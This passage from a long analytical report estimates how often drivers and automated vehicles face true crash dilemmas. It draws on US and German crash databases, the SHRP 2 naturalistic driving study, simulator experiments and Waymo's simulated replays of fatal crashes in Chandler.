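| Of these, with an execution error | 23% |
| Of these, with a prediction error | 17% |

All percentages are of the whole sample, and the last three rows overlap because many crashes involved more than one kind of error. The planning errors include speeding, which was a factor in 23% of crashes, and illegal manoeuvres, which were a factor in 15%. Mueller also lists following too closely and other aggressive driving, at 3% each.

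IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) reports that self-driving cars might prevent only a third of crashes. The estimate assumes that every vehicle drives itself, never fails to see anything and is never drunk or asleep, but otherwise makes the same mistakes as people, so it is not a forecast. IIHS says the other two-thirds could also be prevented if companies program cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Keeping to a suitable speed would prevent some of them. Even the first third is not guaranteed, because it depends on perfect sensing. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues say it is unclear whether automated vehicles could avoid many of the crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

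The size of the planning group is the most useful result for safety work. Most of the group concerns decisions that a driver makes well before an emergency, such as how fast to go. Choosing a lower speed early helps with both ordinary crashes and dilemmas, without anyone having to decide whose life counts for more. It makes dilemmas less likely because it shrinks the range of distances at which a car can swerve clear but cannot stop.

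None of the five categories is for choosing between victims. The execution category includes "inadequate or incorrect evasive maneuvers", which would presumably cover both a driver who swerved into the wrong person and one who jerked the wheel on an empty road and rolled over. A driver who faced a real dilemma and braked correctly would have made no execution error. IIHS did class some crashes as unavoidable, for example after a blowout or a broken axle. Better driving would not have prevented these crashes, but the driver may still have been able to choose what to hit.

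### Swerving in fatal crashes

Another way to look for dilemmas is to count drivers who swerved. NHTSA's Fatality Analysis Reporting System records every crash on US public roads that leads to a death within 30 days, along with factors for each driver, such as swerving or avoiding. In 2023, the latest year with a published table of these factors, NHTSA listed swerving or avoiding for 1,100 of the 57,939 drivers in fatal crashes (1.9%). By comparison, 18.5% were speeding, racing or driving too fast for the conditions.

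The table lists the factors as unknown for 20,185 drivers, more than a third of the total. Excluding them raises the share who swerved to 2.9%. Counting all of them as possible swerves gives a strict upper limit of 37%, which rules out very little.

The figure is similar for less severe crashes. In 3.0% of those in the causation survey, the vehicle assigned the critical reason was already trying to avoid an earlier danger when the critical event happened.

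Swerving is a poor proxy for a dilemma because some drivers swerve without facing one and others face one without swerving. The 1,100 drivers include people who swerved because of wind or a slippery surface, which involves no choice between victims. NHTSA's table does not separate them from those who swerved to avoid a vehicle or a person. Figures from FMCSA, the federal agency for truck and bus safety, suggest that at least one of the more relevant groups is small. In 2019 it counted "vehicle in road" as a factor for 67 of 39,173 drivers of passenger vehicles in fatal crashes, and 52 of the 67 were in crashes with more than one vehicle. Even swerving around an obstacle usually endangers nobody new. For example, a driver who steers into a ditch to avoid a sheet of metal puts the same people at risk either way.

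The count also misses dilemmas, because a driver who has a choice of whom to hit may brake in a straight line or freeze instead of swerving. This gap would be much larger for automated cars. If companies follow Davnall's rule and have their cars always brake in a straight line, the count would include none of the dilemmas those cars face, however often they occur.

The count should also include some swerves that appear to endanger no one outside the car. A driver who hits a tree to avoid a child puts the people in the car at risk to spare someone outside it. If a collision was unavoidable and neither path was clearly better, this was a strict dilemma, but in a national table it looks much like a skid on ice.

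### Swerving around debris

Crashes involving road debris show more clearly what happens after a swerve. Tefft (2016), in *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011–2014*, written for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, estimates that debris contributed to about 50,700 police-reported crashes a year, with 9,800 injuries and 125 deaths. About 7,800 of those crashes, with 47 deaths a year, involved a driver trying to avoid an object. Tefft searched a sample of towed-vehicle crashes for possible debris cases, read the descriptions of all 132 he found, and confirmed 92. He then used the confirmed shares to adjust counts from two larger national databases that lack such descriptions.

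AAA's *More than 200,000 Crashes Are Caused by Road Debris* (2016) reports as its main result that nearly 37% of debris deaths followed a swerve, and warns that overcorrecting at the last minute can make things worse. When a driver tried to avoid debris, 5.9 people died per 1,000 crashes, compared with 2.2 when a vehicle struck something on the road and 1.4 when the first event was a collision with an object that fell from another vehicle.

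The avoidance crashes include only failed swerves, because a successful swerve leaves no crash to record. They may also have happened at higher speeds or around larger objects than the crashes in which drivers hit the debris. The comparison therefore isn't quite enough to conclude that drivers should just hit the debris. The rates do show that a failed swerve is dangerous, which fits Davnall's argument about losing grip.

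Tefft's appendix is more useful for counting dilemmas, because it briefly describes how each crash went. Among the confirmed avoidance crashes, 17 descriptions have a driver swerving, steering or otherwise manoeuvring around something. In 14 of them, the car hit a barrier, pole, tree or similar object, or rolled over, and no other vehicle was involved. Other vehicles were involved in the remaining three:

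- A driver swerved across three lanes and hit a concrete barrier. A second vehicle stopped to avoid the first, and a third ran into the back of it.
- A driver swerved to avoid a cooler, and another vehicle struck the left side of the car.
- Two drivers left the road to avoid debris, came back onto it, and collided with each other. One of them also hit a third vehicle.

About 18% of these swerves brought someone else into the crash. With only 17 crashes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 43%.

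Even these three don't look much like strict dilemmas, in which no path is clearly better. Driving over a cooler would almost certainly have been better for everyone than getting hit from the side. An automated car's difficulty would be telling a cooler from a concrete block in time, which is a problem of perception. Crashes where a person is ahead could be different, but we can't tell from descriptions of debris crashes.

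### What German records add

GIDAS, the German in-depth crash study, avoids one weakness of the American survey because it selects crashes by injury, whether or not a car needs towing, and so includes pedestrians and cyclists. Its teams go to crash scenes around Hanover and Dresden, document the vehicles, injuries and road layout, and reconstruct the speeds and paths of those involved.

A researcher could use a GIDAS reconstruction to work out whether the car had room to swerve. To identify a dilemma, the researcher would also need to know who was in that space, and GIDAS does not appear to have a standard entry for people there. It describes the participants in a crash, which excludes a bystander on the pavement who was not hit. Such a person might appear in a witness statement or photograph, but the researcher would have to check each case.

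The accident researcher Thomas Winkle started with 1.28 million crashes that German police had recorded and selected 374 that happened in poor visibility, to find situations in which developers should test automated vehicles. Those 374 are about 0.03% of the total, but that percentage reflects how he chose the cases and doesn't measure how common dilemmas are.

Crashes in poor visibility are unlikely to involve strict dilemmas. A system that detects a pedestrian late, through fog or glare, has little time to compare paths and may not have detected anyone in the alternative path. As with GIDAS, the coding does not seem to record whether anyone was in that path. But 374 cases are few enough that someone could read each one and look for dilemmas.

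### A chain of shares

The table below gives an estimate for US drivers in fatal crashes in 2023, combining what the records measure with guesses about the rest. It starts with drivers who swerved, because swerving is the only evasive action that the national table of driver factors identifies, and corrects at the end for all other drivers.

| Step | Value | Measured or assumed | Drivers left |
|---|---|---|---|
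| Drivers in fatal crashes | 57,939 | Measured | 57,939 |
| Swerved or avoided something | 2.9% | Measured, but assumes that drivers with unknown factors are like the rest | 1,690 |
| The swerve drew in another road user | 18% | Measured in 17 debris crashes, assumed to hold for other swerves | 300 |
| Braking would not have prevented a collision | 50% | Assumed | 150 |
| The driver had time to tell, and no path was clearly better | 20% | Assumed | 30 |
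| Dilemmas with no recorded swerve, or with a swerve that put only the car's occupants at risk | × 5 | Assumed | 150 |

This gives about 150 drivers a year who faced a dilemma, or one in 390 drivers in fatal crashes. Americans drove 3.25 trillion miles in 2023, so that is one dilemma per 22 billion miles. These figures exclude dilemmas in crashes that killed nobody.

The total depends heavily on the three assumed values. If braking would have failed in only 20% of the cases, 5% of those had no clearly better path, and the final correction is a doubling, the total falls to about six drivers a year, which is within the range that Templeton's guess implies. With 90%, 50% and a factor of ten instead, it rises to about 1,340, or one driver in 43. Neither set of values is absurd, yet the totals differ by a factor of more than 200. The debris figure adds uncertainty, since using 4% or 43% instead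 of 18% would change the middle estimate to roughly 30 or 370.

All of this describes human drivers, so it applies only roughly to automated cars. The final correction is probably the easiest to improve, because cameras in ordinary cars can show how often drivers brake, swerve or do nothing.

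## What drivers do in the last seconds before a crash

The largest collection of video from ordinary cars comes from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2). Between 2010 and 2013, about 3,400 volunteers at six US sites drove cars fitted with recording equipment. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) describes four cameras that filmed the driver's face, the driver's hands, the road ahead and the road behind, and sensors that logged speed, braking and the distance to vehicles in front. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data* reports a total of about 35 million miles of driving and more than a million hours of video.

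There was too much footage to watch in full, so the researchers used software to flag signs of trouble, such as braking at 0.65 g or more, which uses about four-fifths of the grip on a typical dry road. Trained reviewers then checked the flagged moments on video, starting with the most violent. Of the moments flagged for hard braking, 22% were real conflicts. The searches for sudden sideways movement were right at most 3% of the time and found few near-crashes. A driver who avoided a crash by steering smoothly might not have triggered any of these searches, so the database may understate how often drivers steer out of trouble.

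"Crash" has a very broad meaning in SHRP 2. It covers any contact that measurably transfers energy, and any unplanned departure from the road by even one tyre. An event counts as a near-crash whether it was the volunteer or another road user who had to take evasive action. Hankey and colleagues give these counts:

| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Severe crash (for example with an airbag, injury or rollover) | 112 |
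| Less severe crash, but probably reportable to the police | 159 |
| Minor contact | 633 |
| Low-risk tyre strike, such as clipping a kerb | 637 |
| Near-crash | 2,705 |

Their total is 1,549 crashes, eight more than the table shows, because the project's website leaves out some rollovers. They expected that many near-crashes were still undetected, and later work supports this. *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020) uses 1,877 crashes and 6,881 near-crashes, and *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) gives rounded figures of 2,000 and 7,000.

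Goodall's rate of one vehicle in a fatal crash per 65 million miles implies only about half a case in 35 million miles. There are far more near-crashes, but none can be a strict dilemma, because the vehicles avoided a collision. They are useful mainly for showing how people react when a collision can still be avoided.

### Whether drivers brake, steer or do nothing

*Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two studies of rear-end conflicts in SHRP 2. Markkula and colleagues (2016) found that drivers took evasive action in the great majority of these crashes and near-crashes, and reacted more strongly in more urgent situations. For the near-crashes, the first result follows partly from the definition, since an event counts as a near-crash only if somebody needed to take evasive action.

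Sarkar and colleagues (2021) studied whether drivers braked or steered. Steering depended on having an escape path, though the study did not define exactly when a path counted as available. Drivers tended to brake if little time remained once they noticed the danger. Given the distances needed to stop and to swerve, braking in that situation makes sense at moderate city speeds but can be a mistake on a fast road.

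Drivers do not always prefer braking when time is short. In a 1991 simulator experiment by Lechner and Malaterre, a car pulled out from the right at a junction and stopped in the driver's path, 2.0 to 2.8 seconds before a collision. Drivers with more time tended to brake or to steer behind the other car. Those with less time tended to swerve in front of it, often without braking. About 80% of the participants crashed.

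Studies of real crashes disagree about how often drivers react at all. Kaplan and Prato (2012) found an evasive reaction in 32% of cases, while Riexinger and colleagues (2019) found one in 100%. Johnson and colleagues think data quality is the most likely explanation.

Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, describe limits of crash data that could produce such a gap. Crash reconstructions usually contain very little information about the time before impact. Many cars have event data recorders, but before a crash these often take only one to five readings per second. If a driver going at 50 km/h brakes fully for the last half-second, the car slows by about 14 km/h, but a recorder that takes one reading per second may miss the change completely.

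Poor data are therefore likely to make a late reaction look like no reaction, so the 32% figure is the more doubtful of the two. Part of the difference may still be real, because Riexinger and colleagues studied only collisions in which a vehicle had crossed the centre line.

The rough estimate of about 150 dilemmas a year among US drivers in fatal crashes started from the 2.9% of drivers whom NHTSA's data list as swerving or avoiding something. If those data capture only 32% of such manoeuvres, the true share is about 9%. The estimate multiplied its result by five to allow for dilemmas with no recorded swerve, among other things, but the missing manoeuvres alone would require a factor of three.

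### An oncoming car in the driver's lane

Johnson and Engström work for the robotaxi company Waymo, and their co-authors are at the University of Leeds. Waymo has a stake in the subject because it compares its driving system with a model of an attentive human driver. The researchers' experiment is the closest available test of Goodall's bridge case, where the oncoming bus might still swing back.

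In one study, 64 people with UK driving licences used a stationary driving simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a wide screen. Each participant drove along a suburban road at about 40 mph (65 km/h). After about 13 minutes of ordinary traffic, an oncoming car began to drift across the centre line, on course for a collision 5.15 seconds later. Nobody had warned the participants, and each faced only one such event, so they could not learn to expect it.

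The oncoming car followed one of three fixed routes:

| Version | Where the oncoming car went | Drivers who avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Steep | Across the driver's lane to the kerb side | 19 of 21 |
| Medium | Into the middle of the lane, straight at the driver | 3 of 22 |
| Shallow | Only partly into the lane, near the centre line | 20 of 21 |

Drivers had the same amount of time in all three versions. In the steep version, they escaped towards the centre of the road, and in the shallow version they moved slightly towards the kerb. In the medium version, some steered one way and then the other, and most also braked. The three who missed the car all steered towards the centre without braking. Two of them then ran off the road while correcting, so only one of the 22 drivers both missed the car and stayed on the road.

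The researchers attribute the difference to how uncertain the other car's path was. They calculated every position each car could reach over the next four seconds, given limits on how hard it could brake, accelerate and turn. They then removed from the participant's set every position the oncoming car might also occupy. Any area left was safe whatever the oncoming car did, within the assumed limits.

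In the steep version, a safe area opened up once the oncoming car had gone too far across to return to its own lane in time. In the shallow version, one usually opened up a second or more earlier. This assumes that the oncoming car would not swerve further towards the kerb. In the medium version, the safe area disappeared when the car crossed the line, and in the worked example it never came back. The driver could still get past, but no path was certain to be safe.

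Participants typically began to brake or steer 3.5 to 4 seconds after the drift started, which left them little more than a second. An automated system could respond sooner, but it could not predict any better whether the other driver was about to turn back. It would have to rely on probabilities, as Goodall's scoring formula does.

In the medium version, the only drivers who escaped had not braked. This does not refute the engineers' advice to brake, because the researchers counted any contact as a collision, whatever the speed. At the braking limit they assume, one second of full braking would take about 29 km/h off the driver's speed, which would make a head-on crash much less severe. The simulator was fairly basic and nobody was in real danger, so the contrast between the three versions is more reliable than the exact crash rates.

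### Judging a crash by how it ended

In the medium version, 19 drivers crashed even though they had an escape path. The path was safe only because the researchers had programmed the oncoming car to keep going. If it had returned to its own lane, the three successful drivers would probably have hit it, and several of those who crashed would have got past. Johnson and colleagues warn against hindsight bias, here meaning judging a manoeuvre by an outcome the driver could not have known.

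They find this bias in earlier research. In a 2019 simulator study by Li and colleagues, an oncoming car crossed the driver's lane and kept going. About half of the participants only braked, and 16% braked and steered the same way as the other car. Both groups typically crashed. The remaining third steered the opposite way, and all of them avoided a crash. Steering the same way as the other car would have worked if that car had turned back, and it was the right response in the shallow version of the Waymo and Leeds experiment, though some researchers have called it irrational.

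Hindsight can make dilemmas look more or less common than they are. An investigator reconstructing a crash may find two possible paths, each leading to a different person, and count the crash as a choice between victims. If the driver couldn't have known where either person would be a second later, the case fails the condition that the system can recognize the choice in time. The investigator may also find a path that would have avoided everyone and conclude that there was no dilemma, although nobody could have known beforehand that the path was safe.

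Hindsight creates fewer problems when the danger is stationary, such as a broken-down truck, because its position is not in doubt, but the textbook cases mostly involve moving people and vehicles.

### A crash programmed to be unavoidable

In *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices*, Pradhan, Jeong and Ross tested whether drivers notice when they face a dilemma. They put 16 drivers in a simulator in which a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into the driver's lane. Everyone was travelling at about 30 mph. The brakes failed at the critical moment. A driver could carry on into the truck, swerve left into the school bus, or swerve right into barrels or a concrete barrier.

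Nine drivers swerved left, three swerved right and four did not swerve. Fourteen pressed the brake pedal, which had no effect. Afterwards, the researchers showed the participants a video of the scenario and asked which response was the most ethical. Eleven of the 16 (69%) chose one that would have spared the bus, but seven (44%) had spared it while driving. Half of the participants had done what they later called most ethical. With so few participants, the difference between 69% and 44% could easily be due to chance.

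The comparison is also weak because four of the 11 people who spared the bus in the interview did so by choosing to brake, which was not an option in the experiment. They may have meant that they would try to stop, not that they would accept a head-on crash to protect the bus.

All of the drivers described the event as sudden or unexpected, and none explicitly called it an ethical choice. Ten did not wish they had acted differently, and most of them seemed to think they had no other option. Six did have regrets, and most of them wished they had driven more slowly or paid more attention, which is close to Chatham's point about earlier mistakes. The researchers are not sure that the drivers recognised the school bus, because the truck may have taken all their attention.

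Pradhan and colleagues tried to create a choice between victims, but apparently none of their 16 participants noticed one. With a sample that small, the true share of people who would describe the event as a choice could still be as high as about 17%. The estimate for fatal crashes assumed that in 20% of the remaining cases the driver had time to tell what the options were and no path was clearly better. That share now looks too high for human drivers.

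An automated system that tracks every object around the car would still detect a school bus when a truck suddenly appeared. Faster and wider perception should prevent many crashes, but in those that remain, the software could identify a choice that a human driver would not have noticed.

Even this scenario may not have been a strict dilemma, because hitting barrels at 30 mph would probably have been better for everyone than hitting a truck head-on or striking a school bus. The researchers chose the scenario from several candidates after talking to industry partners, and they disabled the brakes, but the case was still doubtful. This suggests that it is hard to satisfy all five conditions at once.

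### Who was in the escape path

SHRP 2's event codes do not quite record whether a person was in the escape path. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Researcher Dictionary for Safety Critical Event Video Reduction Data* (2015) defines the codes. For each event, reviewers record how many other road users took part or restricted "the subject vehicle's ability to maneuver", and the type and position of up to two of them. A cyclist who blocked a swerve could therefore appear in the data.

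The codes do not separate people who blocked an escape path from people who were involved in the event in some other way. The codes also describe the moment the conflict began, which may be several seconds before the driver had to act. Another code counts the lanes the car could easily have moved into, whether or not anyone was in them. No code records whether a path was still open at the last moment, or whom the car would have hit by taking it. Reviewers also write a short account of each event and may mention a bystander, but they don't have to.

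Researchers could get this information by going back to the video. They could begin with the 904 crashes in the original file that were more serious than a low-risk tyre strike, since near-crashes cannot be strict dilemmas. The existing codes would help them decide which to watch first, because reviewers can enter two conflicts for one event, such as when a driver avoids the car in front by steering into a ditch. In such a crash, the driver at least had more than one path.

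Software could help sort the crashes. *ScVLM* (2024) applies a vision-language model, which describes images in words, to five-second clips of SHRP 2 events. People would still have to check its results, because whether a crash counts as a dilemma could depend on a bystander at the edge of the picture.

The next step would be to work out which paths were open. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, show that this is possible but slow. They studied near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in front of the volunteer. They drew a box around that vehicle in the forward video to work out its position throughout each event. Radar alone was little help because its data had gaps and sometimes mixed up one vehicle with another. They and an earlier team narrowed an initial 685 events to 38, partly because the video was poor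 or incomplete and partly because many events did not suit their purpose.

For each crash, the researchers could then calculate which paths the car's grip allowed, much as Johnson and colleagues did, and note whether each path contained a person, an occupied vehicle, an object or nothing. They would need a separate code for "cannot tell", because the forward camera should show most of the space a car would swerve into, but both outside cameras could miss a vehicle right beside the car.

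The reviewers should first watch the video only up to the last moment when the driver could still have changed the outcome. They would list the open paths and who was likely to be in them, then watch the rest and make the list again. Comparing the two lists would show how many apparent dilemmas exist only in hindsight.

Several people would have to judge each crash independently, because the judgements are difficult. Even when coding which evasive manoeuvre the driver had made, SHRP 2's original reviewers matched the experts only 70–80% of the time. McClafferty and Walker (2024) offer a good model in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*. They had three people rate the same near-crashes with minimal guidance, then wrote detailed definitions and tested them in further rounds. Training and reference materials improved agreement.

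A team would also need a separate agreement to analyse the forward video in detail, because the Transportation Research Board does not allow registered users of the project's website to download it. *SynSHRP 2 Dataset Data Dictionary* (2025) describes a version with artificial still images based on the video. These would be a risky substitute, because the result could depend on whether one particular pedestrian was really there.

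If such a study found no strict dilemma in the 904 crashes, and the video was clear enough to judge all of them, the highest plausible rate would be about one in 300 crashes. For the 271 crashes that were probably reportable to the police, it would be about one in 90. The result would be much less informative about the rate per mile. Even if the reviewers had found every crash, there could be as many as one dilemma per 12 million miles, or roughly 280,000 a year at the 2023 level of US driving, most of them presumably in minor crashes. Finding even one clear case would give the first lower limit above zero.

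## Fatal crashes in Chandler replayed with a driving system

Naturalistic studies record few severe crashes, and they show only what human drivers did. Counterfactual simulation can suggest what a driving system would have done instead. Researchers reconstruct a real crash, replace one of the drivers with software, and rerun the event. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers. The crashes that the system failed to avoid matter most here, because a strict dilemma requires an unavoidable collision.

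### How the researchers rebuilt the crashes

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The researchers obtained records for 92 of them and dropped one because the road had changed too much. In the remaining 91, they looked only at the first two road users to collide. They replaced drivers of cars and other light vehicles with Waymo's system, but not motorcyclists, truck drivers or anyone towing a trailer. The road also had to be on Waymo's map and have a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h) or less, to match the operational design domain of its driverless service at the time. That left 72 crashes. In some, both drivers qualified, so there were 91 simulations, 52 with Waymo's system as the initiator and 39 with it as the responder.

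An outside engineering firm did the reconstructions without knowing who would use them or why. It estimated how each vehicle moved before the impact and when any traffic lights changed, using police reports, scene diagrams, photographs and witness statements, plus event recorder data and surveillance footage where these existed. Waymo then loaded the reconstructions into its simulator, which models the road, nearby buildings and trees, and what the car's sensors would detect.

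Solin (2025), in *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, explains that a car driving just 1 m/s slower for the ten seconds before a crash ends up 10 m further back and may miss the crash without reacting to anything. Waymo's system keeps to the speed limit, so if it replaced a speeding driver, it could avoid the crash in this way. The researchers therefore adjusted its starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The system began out of sensor range of the other road user and then drove as it normally would. The other road user followed a fixed course and never reacted.

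Each reconstruction is a single version of events, and small errors in it can change the outcome. A car at 45 mph covers 10 m in half a second, so a half-second error in when another driver began to turn could decide whether the cars collide. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the system avoided some junction crashes by small margins. They ran every simulation five times and reported the worst result, but the repeats tested only variation in the software, not errors in the reconstruction. The biggest gap for counting dilemmas is that the reconstructions mostly leave out uninvolved traffic.

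### Which crashes the system avoided

When Waymo's system replaced the driver who initiated the crash, it avoided all 52 crashes without an urgent manoeuvre. It mostly only had to drive normally, because each crash began with something unexpected that a human driver did. It stopped at the red lights that drivers had run, and it stayed in its lane in replays of the six single-vehicle crashes, where the driver had drifted off the road. The result shows that the system would not repeat these human mistakes, but the replays did not test for mistakes that only a machine would make.

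The responder simulations are a harder test because the other road user still does the dangerous thing:

| Type of crash | Simulations as responder | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hit from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

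Waymo's *Replaying real life*, a 2021 blog post about the study, describes one red-light crash replayed with the system in each car's role. As the initiator, the system obeyed the speed limit and stopped at the light. As the responder, it approached on green, predicted that the speeding car would not stop, and slowed until that car had passed.

The researchers called a manoeuvre urgent if the car braked at more than 0.5 g or turned faster than 8.3 degrees per second. The system needed no urgent manoeuvre in 20 of the 32 responder crashes it avoided (62.5%). The blog post exaggerates by calling this the "vast majority", but it is still a surprisingly high share for fatal crashes. Many of the original drivers may have been distracted or otherwise slow to react. The reconstructions may also have made some crashes easier to avoid than they really were, for instance by leaving out a vehicle that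 had blocked the driver's view. Scanlon and colleagues raise both possibilities and can't tell which matters more.

The system also avoided all 20 crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. In seven of these, it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, for example by drifting into a cycle lane. In the other 13, the pedestrian or cyclist did something unexpected. Nine of the ten pedestrians had crossed the road away from a crossing or against the lights, and the tenth was jogging in a traffic lane on a 45 mph road.

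These 13 cases are the closest in the study to the textbook dilemma about pedestrians, and none ended in a collision in the simulations. With so few cases, though, the system might still be unable to avoid a collision in as many as 21% of such conflicts.

The two head-on cases resemble Goodall's bridge because an oncoming vehicle moved into the car's lane. In the first, the system braked and let the vehicle pass in front. In the second, it moved to the right within its lane and let the vehicle pass behind. Neither manoeuvre took the car into anyone else's path. However, as in the Waymo and Leeds simulator experiment, the oncoming vehicle would have kept going whatever the system did.

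### Testing the seven crashes that remained

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The car was waiting at a red light in one, pulling away from a light in another, and travelling at a constant speed in the third. In later work, the researchers treat all three as collisions that the car could not have prevented or softened. If that is right, the crashes do not meet the condition that a second path must be open.

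That judgement is easiest to accept for a car boxed in at a light, but the paper does not say whether the waiting car was first in the queue. If it was, it could in principle have escaped by driving into the junction, at the risk of hitting cross traffic. The third crash is the hardest of the three to rule out because the car was moving and could at least have steered, and the paper does not give the vehicles' speeds or say what was in the next lane.

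The other four crashes involved someone turning left across the path of Waymo's system. The table gives the speed at impact and the highest risk of serious injury to anyone involved. The last two columns are rough calculations that again assume a friction coefficient of 0.8. They show how much further the car would have needed to stop, and how long it could have been braking fully before impact if it had started at 45 mph, the highest speed limit in the study.

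| Who turned left | Impact speed, human / Waymo | Injury risk, human / Waymo | Extra distance needed to stop | Time for full braking from 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist from the side | 43 / 35 mph | 48% / 37% | 16 m | 0.6 s |
| Oncoming car A | 51 / 29 mph | 29% / 12% | 11 m | 0.9 s |
| Oncoming car B | 39 / 13 mph | 11% / 0.7% | 2 m | 1.8 s |
| Oncoming car C | 42 / 24 mph | 29% / 13% | 7 m | 1.2 s |

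The first condition requires that every possible manoeuvre would have failed, but a simulated collision shows only that the system's own manoeuvre failed. Scanlon and colleagues attribute all four collisions to a lack of time, though they did not simulate the other paths.

The crash with the motorcyclist probably doesn't meet the second condition. Moving 2 m sideways takes about 0.7 seconds even when the car uses all of its tyres' grip, and the system seems to have had less time than that. In the other three crashes, the system may have had time to swerve, although a car turning across a lane blocks more than 2 m of the lane.

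The third condition, that the paths harm different people, cannot be checked because the researchers generally did not know what the surrounding traffic was doing. A swerve might have led into another car, a cyclist or an empty lane. The fourth condition can be only partly checked. The system took evasive action before each of these impacts, so it had detected the danger, but the paper does not report whether the system compared alternative paths or had time to.

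The injury estimates help show whether the last condition holds, that no path is clearly better for everyone. Braking behind oncoming car B left a 0.7% risk of serious injury. A swerve that endangered somebody else would almost certainly have been worse, so this was not a strict dilemma. For cars A and C, braking left a risk of 12% or 13%, and a swerve could conceivably have reduced it by moving the danger to someone else.

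None of the seven crashes is therefore a confirmed strict dilemma, but Cars A and C and the moving car that another vehicle hit from behind may have faced one. These three cars are about one in 30 of the 91 simulated vehicles. With only 91 vehicles, the Chandler sample is much too small to confirm or refute the earlier rough estimate of one in 390 drivers in fatal crashes.

Even three may be an undercount, because traffic was missing from the replays. The system avoided 12 responder crashes with an urgent manoeuvre. If a real vehicle or person was in the car's new path in any of them, the manoeuvre might have caused a different collision, and the original conflict might even have been a dilemma. This is less of a concern where the system only braked, but the paper does not list the manoeuvre for each crash.

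Waymo could settle much of this by replaying the open cases in its simulator. It could try every path the tyres' grip allows, then add plausible traffic and see which paths still avoid a collision.

### An attentive human driver in the same conflicts

Many drivers in fatal crashes are drunk, tired or distracted, so doing better than they did is a low standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares Waymo's system with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. The model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is more consistently attentive than any real one.

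The model driver starts with an expectation, for example that an oncoming car will wait before turning, and abandons it as contrary evidence builds up. How long this takes depends on how quickly the danger becomes obvious. Waymo fitted these response times, and the strength of braking and steering, to recordings of real drivers. The researchers then tried braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right in each conflict.

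The model excludes swerves that leave the road or hit a fixed object such as a raised kerb, so its driver never mounts the pavement. Templeton predicted much the same of automated cars. The model does not compare possible victims.

The comparison leaves out the three crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, and the 20 that Waymo's system avoided without an urgent manoeuvre. In the remaining 16 conflicts the results were:

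| | Waymo's system | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Collisions made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Collisions not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Two fewer collisions in 16 conflicts is weak evidence that Waymo's system is better than the model driver. If they were equally good, the system would still have a one-in-four chance of coming out ahead in both conflicts where their results differed. The injury estimates are somewhat stronger evidence, because the system did better in all six conflicts where the model driver crashed.

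The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash, because the model driver starts with the speed and position that Waymo's system had when the conflict began. In one case, this made the estimated injury risk slightly higher than in the real crash. The original driver had been going just below the speed limit, while the model driver started at the limit and did not brake in time.

In all six of the model driver's crashes, another vehicle turned left across its path. In three of them, the model driver had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. An attentive human would have had no time to choose anything in those three crashes, so they could not be strict dilemmas for a human. Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo's system did better mainly because it responded earlier.

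The result also depends on the model driver's response time, which Waymo sets. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the model as the benchmark that the company's software must meet in simulated tests, and explains that changing the response time makes the test easier or harder.

*Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers, compared the reference driver models in a United Nations regulation on automated driving with real drivers in dangerous situations. The models did not perform like the competent and careful drivers they are supposed to represent. This doesn't show that Waymo's driver model has the same fault, but it is a reason for outsiders to test it.

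### How far the Chandler results reach

Everyone who wrote the two studies worked for Waymo, which has an interest in a good result. Hiring an outside firm that did not know the purpose removes one source of bias. It does not address possible bias in the simulations, which an outsider could not repeat without Waymo's software.

With only 39 responder simulations, the plausible range around the 82% success rate is about 67% to 91%, before allowing for any errors in the reconstructions. Chandler is also not typical of the country. Scanlon and colleagues show that crashes between crossing or turning vehicles make up a larger share of fatal crashes there than in the rest of the Phoenix area, and that the area as a whole has fewer single-vehicle crashes and more pedestrian crashes than the rest of the United States.

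The exclusions matter more for dilemmas than for safety in general. The study left out motorways and any road with a limit above 45 mph, and the road was dry in every crash for which the records gave the surface. A car has the widest choice between braking and swerving at high speed and on slippery roads. The study therefore excluded many of the conditions in which a strict dilemma is most likely, though this was reasonable for a service that did not operate on fast roads.

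Assuming that other road users never react is usually cautious, since real drivers often brake before a crash and make it easier to avoid. But the assumption can also make the system look safer than it is. For example, a car that plans to pass behind a turning vehicle will miss it if it keeps moving, but may hit it if the driver panics and stops. The simulated sensors also performed at their average level, so the study did not test what happens when the system misses or misidentifies someone.

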